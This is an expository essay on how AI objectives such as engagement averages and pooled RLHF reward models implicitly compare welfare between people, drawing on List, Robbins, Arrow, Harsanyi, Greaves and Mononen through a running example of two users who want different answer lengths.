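# Observable Proxies and the Comparison of Welfare Between People in AI Objectives

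## What an objective for many people has to compare

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement about how well things go for one person compared with another. People routinely make such judgements. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives the example of a cook who decides not to serve a dish because one guest finds it revolting, although another guest will be mildly disappointed. The cook has judged the first guest's relief to be larger than the second guest's disappointment. The developers of an AI system that serves many people face the same task on a larger scale. They give the system an objective, which is a quantity it is built to increase, and when people's interests conflict, the objective determines whose gain counts for more.

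Suppose an assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, must have one default style of answer for two users. Ana gains from brief answers and Ben gains from long ones. If both gained from brief answers, the developer could choose that style without comparing the two users' welfare. But here, either default leaves one of them worse off than the other default would. Even if the developer knows for certain which style is better for each user, they may still not know which to choose. A separate setting for each user would remove this conflict, but not conflicts over things that users have to share, such as a developer's limited training effort.

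### Adding up, averaging and protecting the worst-off

Write A(brief) for Ana's welfare when answers are brief, B(brief) for Ben's, and likewise for long answers. A developer who wants the highest total compares A(brief) + B(brief) with A(long) + B(long). Rearranging the terms shows what this involves. The total is higher with brief answers exactly when

A(brief) − A(long) > B(long) − B(brief),

that is, when Ana's gain from brief answers is larger than Ben's loss. Only differences appear on either side. It makes no difference to the result whether Ana leads a comfortable life and Ben a hard one, because a fixed amount added to Ana's welfare under both styles cancels out. Adding up therefore needs a *unit comparison*, a claim about how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, make the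 same point about utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks outcomes by total welfare: it requires comparable gains and losses, and does not require comparable levels.

For a fixed group, averaging welfare leads to the same choice as totaling it. Ana and Ben's average is half their total, so the same style always maximizes both. The two rules can differ only when the number of people varies, a case that Blackorby and colleagues treat for whole populations. The same arithmetic applies to an objective that counts only the users of a service. Suppose a free version of the assistant brings in a newcomer and leaves Ana and Ben as they were. The total rises if the newcomer's welfare is above zero, and the average rises if it is above Ana and Ben's average. To use the total, the developer now needs a zero that means the same for everyone, in addition to the unit comparison. To use the average,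 the developer has to know how the newcomer's level of welfare compares with Ana's and Ben's.

A developer might instead want to protect whoever is worst off. The developer would then find the worse-off person under each style and choose the style whose worse-off person has the higher welfare. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this the maximin ordering. It needs only a *level comparison*, a claim that one person in one state is at least as well off as another person in the same or a different state.

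Maximin can choose a different option from the one with the highest total. Suppose the four possible situations, from worst to best, are Ben with brief answers, Ben with long answers, Ana with long answers, and Ana with brief answers. Maximin selects long answers, however little Ben gains and however much Ana loses. But this order does not determine which style has the higher total. Brief answers do if the gap between Ana's two situations is wider than the gap between Ben's, and long answers do if Ben's gap is wider. This is why Blackorby and Bossert find that level comparisons alone can support maximin but not the utilitarian sum.

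List adds a less familiar type, the *zero-line comparison*, which is a claim that a person is above, at or below a welfare level of zero that means the same for everyone. Zero might mark the boundary between pleasure and pain or, as in Blackorby and colleagues, the point above which a life as a whole is worth living for the person living it. Such a claim mentions only one person, but it allows a comparison between someone above zero and someone below it. A developer would need zero-line comparisons for any rule that gives extra weight to welfare below zero.

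| Comparison | An example | In symbols | Rules that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Ana with long answers is at least as well off as Ben with long answers | A(long) ≥ B(long) | Protecting the worst-off |
| Unit | Ana's gain from brief answers is λ times Ben's gain from long ones | [A(brief) − A(long)] / [B(long) − B(brief)] = λ | Adding up or averaging over a fixed group |
| Zero-line | Ben is below zero with brief answers | B(brief) < 0 | Adding up when the size of the group varies (together with unit comparisons); extra weight below zero |

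In economics, a *social welfare function* is a rule that takes everyone's welfare in a given state and returns one number for the group. The sum and the minimum are both examples. Such functions are part of social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century.

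Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply the idea directly to AI. They imagine an AI agent that sets policies such as tax rates, and they define it as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected social welfare of future states, with later welfare counting for less. The social welfare function this definition can use depends on which comparisons of welfare between people are possible. Under some mild conditions, including that everyone has equal influence on the ranking, they list only the sum if just units of welfare are comparable, the minimum and the maximum if just levels are, and all three if both are. If neither is comparable, they list no function, which follows from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

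An objective that is a sum, an average or a minimum of people's welfare requires comparing welfare between people, because the arithmetic can't be done without it. It would go too far to say that every group decision requires such comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, argues that this broader claim is plainly false on a narrow reading but holds up well on a wider one.

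### Welfare and the numbers that stand for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being, or welfare, as what is ultimately good for a person, not just good as a means to something else. Money is good for Ana because of what she can do with it, so it is not part of her welfare. Philosophers disagree about what is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in sorting their answers into three families.

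According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so brief answers are good for Ana to the extent that they spare her tedium. In desire theories, welfare is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, so if Ana wants her work done by five o'clock and brief answers bring that about, she is better off even if this gives her no pleasure. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for people whatever their attitude towards them. Long answers could benefit Ben in this way if he understands more afterwards.

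The accounts can disagree about a single person. Ana may enjoy brief answers, prefer them, and learn less from them. A hedonist and a defender of an objective list that includes knowledge could then reach opposite verdicts on whether brief answers are good for her. List confines his own argument to welfare as a mental state, which only the person concerned can experience. Those who favour another account still have to weigh people against each other, for example by deciding how much understanding for Ben makes up for how much lost time for Ana.

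*Utility* here means a number that represents welfare, though economists also use the word for a number that represents preferences. Blackorby and colleagues, who use it to mean welfare, note that irrationality, altruism or lack of information can make a person's preferences differ from that person's own good. For example, Ana might ask for a long answer because a colleague will need it.

A utility can be ordinal or cardinal, and a cardinal one contains more information. Suppose there is a third style, medium, and Ana is best off with brief answers, then medium, then long. An *ordinal* utility represents only that order, so any three numbers in the right order will do, and the size of the steps between them has no meaning. A *cardinal* utility also represents how the steps compare, for instance that the move from long to medium does more for Ana than the move from medium to brief. The developer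 can still freely choose the starting point and the size of the unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but any other change would distort the relative sizes of the steps. If u is a cardinal utility for Ana, then a + bu serves equally well for any number a and any positive number b.

Cardinal utility supplies the differences that adding up requires, but it measures Ana's differences only against other differences of Ana's. Ben has his own scale, with his own a and b. A developer could know both scales in full and still have no rate for converting one into the other.

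### Where AI systems combine people's signals

Developers can't observe welfare directly, so they record a *proxy*, which is something observable that they take to indicate welfare, such as a rating, a choice or minutes of use. List's examples include facial expressions, what people say about their pleasure or pain, heartbeat and neural activity. AI developers mostly work with what people do on a screen. The two kinds of system that matter here combine people's signals at different points.

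A recommender is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products that a user sees. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach, which is to show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the items they find most rewarding. *Engagement* covers observed use of a service, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. In outline, the operator logs what users do and fits a statistical model that predicts how likely a given user is to click on an item, reply to it or view it for a long time. A formula then combines these predictions into one score per item, and the highest-scoring items go to the top of the page.

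So far nobody has traded Ana off against Ben. The predictive model learns from both of their histories to predict each of them better, and the two can end up with entirely different pages. The trade-off comes when the operator chooses between versions of the whole system, such as two formulas for merging the predictions. Operators commonly run each version on a separate group of users and keep the one with the higher average engagement. If that average is in minutes, a minute gained from a user like Ana cancels a minute lost from a user like Ben. The operator of the assistant could pick its default style the same way.

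Developers train language models in several stages. One widely used stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The developer adjusts the function until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

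Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this method treats human behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a reward and infers the reward from that behaviour. They add that applied work typically combines the preferences of many people. It usually does this by fitting one scoring function, called a *pooled reward model*, to everyone's feedback.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both supply feedback, although in practice the people who compare answers are often not the people who later use the assistant. For the same request, Ana picks the brief answer and Ben picks the long one. A pooled reward model has no input for who is judging, so it gives each answer a single score, and the gap between the two scores must be a compromise between her choices and his. An operator comparing two recommenders can at least check the logs to see how Ana's and Ben's minutes each changed, but a pooled reward model's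 score does not divide into a part for her and a part for him.

### Two questions about a proxy

Minutes and scores are not welfare, but they can be compared between people, since a minute is as long for Ana as it is for Ben. A developer could therefore obtain the missing rate of exchange by stipulating that the proxy reflects welfare in the same way for everyone, and then reading the comparison off the proxy. The stipulation is a rule that the developer adopts without having established it from evidence. List defends a step of this kind, holding that observation alone cannot settle comparisons between people, but that positing a fixed connection between proxy and welfare can settle them in a way that is not arbitrary. Can a proxy whose link to welfare is stipulated supply the comparison that an AI objective needs?

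A proxy can be a good guide to each person's welfare without showing how one person's gains compare with another's. Suppose Ana's ratings of the assistant rise exactly when her welfare rises, and Ben's do the same for him. Ana might still add a star for a trivial improvement, while Ben adds one only when an answer has made a real difference to his day. Adding up their stars would then count these gains as equal, even though each person's ratings correctly track their own welfare.

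Minutes of use can also be a poor measure of one person's welfare. Ana may spend longer with the assistant when answers are long only because she has to hunt for the line she needs, so her minutes rise while her welfare falls. A researcher can discover this without comparing her welfare with Ben's, for instance by asking her afterwards which session helped her more.

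## Why choices alone do not settle the comparison

If Ana keeps asking for brief answers and Ben for long ones, a developer can tell which style each prefers. With enough choices, the developer can also learn how strongly each prefers that style compared with other things they want. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century that such evidence, however plentiful, can't show whose gain is larger. If so, the developer still needs a stipulation to compare Ana's gain with Ben's.

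### Jevons and Robbins

William Stanley Jevons, one of the first economists to base a theory of prices on utility, argued in *The Theory of Political Economy* that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. Nobody could ever discover the difference if it held "in a like ratio in all directions" (reproduced in Levy and Peart, 2016).

Choices do not reveal a difference in sensitivity that applies equally to everything. Suppose Ana were a thousand times as sensitive as Ben to delay, but no more sensitive than he is to missing information. She would accept very incomplete answers to save a few seconds, and an observer would notice. Now suppose instead that everything, good or bad, affects her a thousand times as much as it affects Ben. She has a thousand times as much to gain from speed and a thousand times as much to lose from missing information, so she makes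 the same trade-off between them as she would if her feelings were of ordinary strength. Jevons concluded that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". He added that his own theory did not need one, since a person deciding what to buy weighs only their own motives against each other.

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, used the point to criticize a popular argument for redistribution. The more income a person has, the less that person values a little more of it. Many economists inferred that a pound means less to a rich man than to a poor man, so moving it from the rich man to the poor man raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise is about one person at different incomes, whereas the conclusion is about two people.

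Robbins asks how two observers could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, neither method helps, because A and B may each claim to have more. Examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins writes that we might find the claim hateful, but we could neither refute it nor prove our own assumption of equality.

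Robbins thought people could keep making such comparisons as long as they did not present them as scientific findings. He accepted that Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get similar satisfaction from equal incomes, and he was content to defend this assumption on grounds of convenience or moral principle.

### How far choices fix a person's utility

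List restates the argument using two theorems about how much a person's choices reveal. He deliberately assumes access to every true statement about each person's preferences, which is more evidence than anyone could collect. If even this evidence does not settle the comparison, the logs of a real system will not settle it either.

Gérard Debreu proved the theorem about simple rankings in 1954. Suppose Ana can rank every pair of options, and her rankings are transitive, so that if she prefers brief answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, she also prefers brief to long. Then an ordinal utility can represent her choices, and so can any increasing transformation of it, which keeps the numbers in the same order.

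John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that choices among lotteries reveal more. A lottery here is an option with a random result, such as a 60% chance of a brief answer and a 40% chance of a long one. Suppose Ana is indifferent between that lottery and a medium answer for certain. If the developer gives brief answers a utility of 0.8 and long ones 0.5, medium answers must get the lottery's expected utility:

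0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Medium answers therefore lie 60% of the way from long to brief, and this proportion is now a fact about Ana's preferences.

The theorem requires two conditions besides a consistent ranking. First, if Ana prefers brief to medium and medium to long, she must prefer some lottery between brief and long to medium, and prefer medium to some other lottery between them. Second, her preference between two options must stay the same when each is combined in a lottery with the same third prize at the same probability. If she meets these conditions, the theorem gives the developer a cardinal utility u for her. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so a + bu represents her preferences equally well for any a and any positive b.

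The same holds for Ben, and no lottery that he accepts or rejects has any bearing on the unit of Ana's scale.

### Doubling Ben's numbers

Suppose the developer has derived utilities for both users from their choices among lotteries. Ana's utility is 0.8 with brief answers and 0.5 with long ones. Ben's is 0.4 with brief answers and 0.6 with long ones. The totals are 1.2 for brief and 1.1 for long, so a developer who adds up utilities makes brief answers the default.

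A colleague working from the same records writes Ben's utilities as 0.8 and 1.2. This doubles the expected utility of every option and every lottery he might face, so it changes none of his choices. The totals are now 1.6 for brief answers and 1.7 for long ones, so long answers become the default.

Ana's gain from brief answers is 0.3 in both versions. Ben's loss from them is 0.2 in the developer's version and 0.4 in the colleague's. The decision changes if Ben's numbers in the developer's version are multiplied by more than 1.5, and none of Ben's choices can show whether the right multiplier is above or below 1.5.

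A developer who wants to protect the worst-off has the same difficulty, as the table shows. The last row adds 1 to both of Ben's original utilities, which also leaves his choices unchanged.

| Ben's utilities (brief, long) | Total with brief / long | Highest total | Lower utility with brief / long | Choice that protects the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1.2 / 1.1 | Brief | 0.4 / 0.5 | Long |
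| 0.8, 1.2 (doubled) | 1.6 / 1.7 | Long | 0.8 / 0.5 | Brief |
| 1.4, 1.6 (raised by 1) | 2.2 / 2.1 | Brief | 0.8 / 0.5 | Brief |

Doubling reverses both decisions. Adding 1 reverses only the choice that protects the worst-off, because the choice based on totals depends only on gains and losses.

Because the doubled version gives Ben a utility above 1, the developer could rule it out by requiring everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1. This requirement is a normalisation, a fixed rule for rescaling each person's numbers before adding them. Using it adds an assumption about how Ana and Ben compare, which their choices neither support nor contradict.

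### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

List turns this into a general test. Two sets of utilities are *informationally equivalent* if they differ only in ways the evidence leaves open, as the developer's and the colleague's do. A statement about people's utilities is meaningful only if it has the same truth value in every equivalent set. "Ben prefers long answers" passes because it is true in all of them. "Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss" fails because it is true if her gain is 0.3 and his loss is 0.2, but false if his loss is 0.4.

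The test's results depend on which changes of scale the evidence allows. The table gives six of the eight conditions List sets out, and its last column concerns Arrow's impossibility theorem.

| What the utilities represent | Changes that make no difference | Level comparisons | Unit comparisons | Zero-line comparisons | Can a rule meet Arrow's requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any increasing transformation, different for each person | No | No | No | No |
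| Each person's order and relative differences | a + bu, with each person's own a and b | No | No | No | No |
| Each person's order, with a shared zero | Any increasing transformation that keeps positive numbers positive, zero at zero and negative numbers negative | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One order across people | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Differences on a shared unit | a + bu, with each person's own a but the same b | No | Yes | No | Yes |
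| Levels and differences on one scale | a + bu, with the same a and b for everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The two remaining conditions allow only multiplication by a positive number, which leaves zero unchanged. If each person has their own multiplier, only zero-line comparisons are meaningful, but if everyone has the same multiplier, all three types of comparison are meaningful.

The top row of the table applies when the developer has users' simple rankings, and the row below it applies when the developer has their choices among lotteries. The developer learns more about each user from the lottery choices, but they do not make any comparison between users meaningful.

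A single ranking of welfare levels across people also does not provide a shared unit for measuring gains and losses. Suppose the developer squares everyone's utilities, which preserves every comparison of levels. Ana's gain goes from 0.3 to 0.39 and Ben's loss stays at 0.2, so the ratio of Ana's gain to Ben's loss rises from 1.5 to 1.95. The statement that Ana's gain is 1.5 times Ben's loss would therefore fail the test.

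### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's utilities into a ranking for the group while meeting some modest requirements. The group ranking has to be complete and transitive, and equivalent sets of utilities have to lead to the same ranking. There are four further conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of utilities.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone has a higher utility under one option than under another, the group ranks it higher.
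- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no person's strict preference always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that if utilities represent only each person's order, and there are at least three options, no rule meets all of these. Majority voting on each pair of options, for example, can produce group preferences that are not transitive. Suppose Ana ranks the styles brief, medium, long; Ben ranks them long, brief, medium; and a third user, Chloe, ranks them medium, long, brief. Two of the three prefer brief to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to brief, so the group's preferences form a circle. Adding up utilities avoids the circle, but the total depends on the choice of scale, as it did when the colleague doubled Ben's numbers.

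List observes that a rule can meet Arrow's requirements under exactly those of his eight conditions in which at least one of the three types of comparison is meaningful, so cardinal utilities alone are not enough.

But a rule can meet Arrow's requirements and still seem unfair. With only a shared zero, a developer could choose the option that puts more people above zero and use Ana's ranking to break ties. This rule satisfies all four conditions, and Ana is not a dictator because a difference in the counts overrides her ranking. Few people would call the rule fair to Ben, so even when a meaningful comparison makes an acceptable rule possible, the developer still has to choose one.

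### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that appears to derive the adding up of people's welfare from assumptions that mention no comparison between people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three assumptions. First, for each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Second, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

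It follows that the sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities can represent the overall ranking, provided that one picks a suitable scale for each person. This proviso is where the comparison goes missing. Suppose a planner's overall ranking matches the sum A + B, with Ben's utilities at 0.4 and 0.6. Write B′ for Ben's doubled utilities. Since B is half of B′,

A + B = A + ½B′.

Both expressions rank every lottery identically. In the left one, Ben's loss from brief answers is two thirds of Ana's gain and counts in full. In the right one, his loss is four thirds of her gain but counts at half weight. An observer who knew the planner's whole ranking could not tell which expression is correct, because only the product of weight and utility affects the ranking. Greaves accepts this criticism and writes that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism, in which some people's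 welfare may count for more than others'.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate objection, which would apply even to a single person. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from attitudes to risk and may not be proportional to welfare. Suppose Ana's welfare is 0 with long answers, 25 with medium ones and 100 with brief ones, but she ranks lotteries by the expected value of the square roots of these numbers, which are 0, 5 and 10. She is then indifferent between a medium answer and an even chance of the other two, although moving from long to medium gives her only a quarter of the welfare gain of moving from long to brief. A planner who adds up such utilities is adding square roots of welfare, which is not utilitarianism because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

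Greaves replies that the objection assumes a more precise idea of welfare than people had before decision theory. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. She thinks earlier talk of well-being probably also settled which lives were better for the people living them, but not the exact ratios between gains. If so, Harsanyi made a vague term precise and did not confuse two quantities.

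Greaves's reply challenges the example, because it is unclear what, other than Ana's attitudes to risk, would make her welfare with medium answers 25 rather than 50. A hedonist might count distinguishable steps of happiness, or measure the firing rate of some group of neurons. Greaves considers both, and doubts that a physical measure of this sort would match how much a change matters to the person. She calls her conclusion about the word tentative. It concerns only the relative sizes of one person's gains, and she expressly sets aside the comparison between people. Even if von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the right measure of Ana's welfare and of Ben's, it gives no rate for converting units of one into units of the other.

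### Recovering the weights from a planner's choices

Harsanyi's later work filled the gap with direct comparisons, such as whether it is better to be Ana with brief answers or Ben with long ones. But anyone who can answer that question has already compared Ana's welfare with Ben's. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* avoids such questions and shows that the weights are often identifiable when the planner's ranking departs from expected utility theory.

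He considers planners who are unsure how to weight people and therefore use a whole set of possible weightings. The weights in each weighting add up to one. The planner values an option at the lowest weighted sum that any of these weightings gives it:

value of x = the minimum, over all weightings λ in the set, of λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x).

If the set contains a single weighting, the rule is weighted utilitarianism. If it contains every possible weighting, the lowest sum is the one that puts all the weight on the worst-off person, so the rule is maximin. Sets between these extremes can give mixtures, such as half the lowest utility plus half the average.

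For Ana and Ben, that mixture gives a weight of three quarters to whoever is worse off and one quarter to the other. Suppose Ben starts out worse off and his situation gradually improves. At first, the planner will give up to three units of Ana's utility for one of his. Once he overtakes her, the planner will give up at most a third of a unit. An observer can see from the planner's choices where this rate changes, which is where Ana's and Ben's utilities are equal. Doubling Ben's numbers would put the change in the wrong place, so the observer can no longer double them freely. Under plain utilitarianism, there is no such point because the rate never changes.

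Mononen proves that this works whenever every redistribution that helps one person and harms another changes the planner's valuation in at least one situation. The utilities are then fixed up to a single transformation a + bu that is the same for everyone, so both level and unit comparisons pass List's test. The exception is utilitarianism, which he calls a "knife-edge case", where the weights stay hidden. The proof assumes that each individual follows expected utility theory and that there are lotteries that are better for one person while everyone else is indifferent. It covers only planners of the type described, and Mononen leaves open whether the method extends to others.

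The comparisons recovered in this way are probably not comparisons of welfare. The evidence for them is the planner's ranking, which reflects how the planner treats people. Suppose Robbins's believer in caste became a planner, counted every satisfaction of his own caste ten times, and then protected whoever was worst off by that count. An observer could identify his utilities exactly and learn from them what he assumes about the two castes, but not whether he is right.

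Planners with different beliefs about people's welfare can also produce the same ranking. Suppose a planner ranks options by the lower of A and B. The ranking would be the same if Ben's true welfare were half of B and the planner doubled it out of partiality before taking the lower figure. Mononen's formula excludes the partial planner because it allows only weights that add up to one, but all of the planner's choices are consistent with this description. His method could help an outsider work out what comparison an existing AI system makes when it ranks options for a group, but a developer who is still deciding what comparison to build in has no such ranking to consult.

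### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". List thinks this view, long orthodox in economics, confuses the question of whether evidence determines the comparison with the question of whether anyone can make it.

In his terms, evidence *determines* a theory if it logically implies the theory. A theory is *underdetermined* if the evidence is consistent with it but does not imply it, in which case some incompatible theory also fits the evidence. The two versions of Ben's utilities are incompatible theories that fit the same evidence. *Indeterminacy* is a stronger, metaphysical condition that requires underdetermination and also that there be no independent fact about which theory is correct.

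Jevons's words suggest only underdetermination. If every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind", there may well be something in each mind that others can't see. A person could also hold that there is no true ratio of Ana's feelings to Ben's, and that asking for one is like asking how many degrees of temperature equal a kilogram. List does not decide between these views. If there is a true ratio, the developer's stipulated rate of exchange may be mistaken even though nobody could detect the mistake. Otherwise, the rate can't be mistaken in that sense, though it may still be unfair or badly chosen for its purpose.

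List uses a parallel with translation to explain why neither view rules out comparison. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers assent to "Gavagai!" whenever the linguist would assent to "Rabbit!". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, is present whenever a rabbit is. With suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, all these translations fit everything the speakers say and do. Because Quine rejected facts that are inaccessible in principle, he concluded that translation is indeterminate. In physics, however, he thought that evidence underdetermines theories without making them indeterminate.

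List compares utilities to meanings in Quine's account of language. If Ana and Ben behave alike in every respect, an observer will naturally attribute the same utilities to them. But the same behaviour also fits the rival hypothesis that Ana is a "utility monster" who feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ben does. The argument requires only that the two problems have the same structure, so it doesn't depend on Quine being right about language. List notes that much of linguistics has moved away from Quine's account.

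People still translate successfully. They settle on a translation scheme through convention and a preference for simplicity, so two English speakers take each other's "rabbit" to mean rabbit without considering the alternatives. Once they adopt a scheme, they can say whether two words have the same meaning relative to it. Similarly, once a developer adopts particular scales for Ana and Ben, arithmetic determines whose gain is larger. List defends one way to choose the scales, which is to stipulate that welfare turns into some observable proxy by the same rule for everyone (the same-conversion assumption).

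The parallel shows that comparison is possible, but the choice of scheme matters more for welfare than for translation. A visitor to Quine's imaginary community could get by equally well with any of the rival dictionaries, because all of them fit everything the speakers do. The rival scales for Ben also fit everything he does, but he gets the long answers he prefers under only one of them. So Ben can ask the developer to justify the choice of scale, and an appeal to simplicity or custom may not satisfy him.

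## How an assumed link between proxy and welfare settles it

To choose scales for Ana and Ben, List starts with evidence beyond their choices. People also smile, wince, hesitate and say how they feel, and observers rely on such signs when they judge who has more at stake. List supposes that an observer could measure signs like these for every person under every option. He calls this a "utopian best case scenario" and does not claim that anyone can do it, but the assumption lets him work out what such measurements could establish.

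### Proxies for levels, changes and the sign of welfare

A proxy for *levels* gives a number for a person's situation, such as a camera's score for how contented Ben looks while the assistant gives him long answers. A proxy for *changes* gives a number for a switch between two situations, such as how much Ben's face brightens when the assistant goes from brief answers to long ones. List also mentions the philosopher Ilmar Waldner's proposal to measure how spontaneously a person picks one option over another in a forced choice, on the assumption that a more spontaneous choice goes with a larger gain. A proxy for the *sign* of welfare has only three values, for positive, zero and negative, and might record whether Ben looks pleased, neutral or pained.

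Proxies for levels and changes need a common scale. The developer can measure smiles in millimetres or inches, but must use the same unit for Ana and Ben.

The *consistency condition* (P4 in List's numbering) also requires each proxy to agree with the person's preferences. If Ben prefers long answers to brief ones, a proxy for his welfare level must be higher when he gets long answers. A proxy for the sign of his welfare must never be lower for the option he prefers.

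The condition is more demanding for changes because it concerns the sizes of gains as well as their direction. List assumes that the observer knows everyone's choices among lotteries, and so knows how each person's gains compare with that person's other gains. There must be a choice of unit for each person under which a single increasing curve converts everyone's gains into readings. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a smaller and a larger possible gain, with the larger 1.5 times the smaller for both. Both smaller gains give a reading of 5, but Ana's larger gain gives 9 and Ben's gives 6. No choice of units puts these readings on one curve, so the proxy does not meet the condition. An observer with enough data can therefore discover that a proxy for changes fails the condition.

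### What the same-conversion assumption adds

A proxy that meets the consistency condition still leaves the comparison open. The condition guarantees that the developer *could* assign utilities so that welfare turns into the proxy by one rule for everybody. It does not oblige the developer to do so. The *same-conversion assumption* (List's N1) is the further requirement that only such assignments are adequate. For changes, it is

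gᵢ(x, y) = ψ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) for every person i,

where gᵢ(x, y) is the proxy reading when person i switches from y to x, uᵢ is that person's utility, and ψ is an increasing function. The reading and the utility carry a subscript for the person, but ψ does not. Everyone's gains turn into readings by the same ψ.

List argues that this prevents anyone from rescaling one person's utilities alone. Suppose gains of 0.3 for Ana and Ben each give a reading of 6, and the developer's colleague doubles Ben's utilities as before, so his gain becomes 0.6. No single increasing rule can give a reading of 6 for both Ana's 0.3 and Ben's 0.6. The colleague could change the rule so that a gain of 0.6 gives a reading of 6, but then Ana's gain must also be 0.6, and her utilities double along with Ben's. In general, multiplying one person's utilities by b replaces ψ(t) with ψ(t/b), and since the new rule applies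 to everyone, everyone's utilities must be multiplied by b.

The colleague may still add 1 to Ben's utilities alone, since this doesn't change any of his gains. So each person keeps their own starting point a, but they share the unit b. This is the condition under which unit comparisons pass List's test.

The argument for levels has the same form. If Ana and Ben have equal readings, they are equally well off, so any transformation of Ben's utilities must also apply to Ana's, and level comparisons come out the same whichever scale the developer picks. For the sign of welfare, the rule is fixed, since a positive reading means a utility above zero. The developer can stretch Ben's positive utilities without changing Ana's, as long as Ben's stay positive, so only comparisons with zero are meaningful.

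| Proxy for | What the developer knows about preferences | Comparisons that the same-conversion assumption settles |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Simple rankings | Level |
| Levels | Choices among lotteries | Level and unit |
| Changes | Choices among lotteries | Unit |
| Sign of welfare | Simple rankings or choices among lotteries | Zero-line |

Lottery choices make a proxy for welfare levels more informative. Suppose the proxy gives the same reading for Ana with long answers as for Ben with brief ones, and the same reading for Ana with brief answers as for Ben with long ones. The difference in welfare between the two styles is then the same size for both people, and each person's lottery choices show how large all their other gains are relative to that difference.

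Without lottery choices, a developer who adds or averages level readings assumes, in addition to a common rule, that each extra point on the proxy stands for the same amount of welfare. Suppose Ana's reading is 8 with brief answers and 6 with long ones, while Ben's is 3 with brief answers and 4 with long ones. The readings total 11 for brief answers and 10 for long ones. But readings of 3, 4, 6 and 8 could also stand for welfare of 0, 5, 6 and 7. This conversion is still increasing and the same for both people, yet the totals become 7 for brief answers and 11 for long ones, which reverses the ranking.

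### Ana and Ben with a camera

The assistant's developer has data on lottery choices, so a proxy for changes in welfare can supply the missing rate of exchange between Ana's scale and Ben's. On the developer's original scales, brief answers raise Ana from 0.5 to 0.8 and long answers raise Ben from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose the developer also offers Ben long answers with diagrams. Ben is indifferent between plain long answers for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of long answers with diagrams and a one-third chance of brief answers. Plain long answers are therefore two thirds of the way from brief answers to diagrams on his scale, so going from brief answers to diagrams is worth 1.5 times as much to him as going from brief answers to plain long ones. This puts diagrams at 0.7.

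A camera now scores how much each person's face brightens after a switch. The score is 6 both when Ana goes from long answers to brief ones and when Ben goes from brief answers to diagrams. Under the same-conversion assumption, those two gains are equal. Compared with brief answers, plain long answers give Ben two thirds of the gain he gets from diagrams, so if brief answers are the default, he loses two thirds of what Ana gains. Brief answers therefore have the higher total, as they did on the developer's original scales.

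The camera gives a score of 5 when Ben goes from brief answers to plain long ones. His score rises more slowly than his gain, since his gain at a score of 6 is 1.5 times his gain at a score of 5. The developer therefore can't divide his 5 by Ana's 6 and conclude that his gain is five sixths of hers. The developer uses the camera only to find a gain of Ben's that matches a gain of Ana's, and uses Ben's lottery choices to measure his other gains against it.

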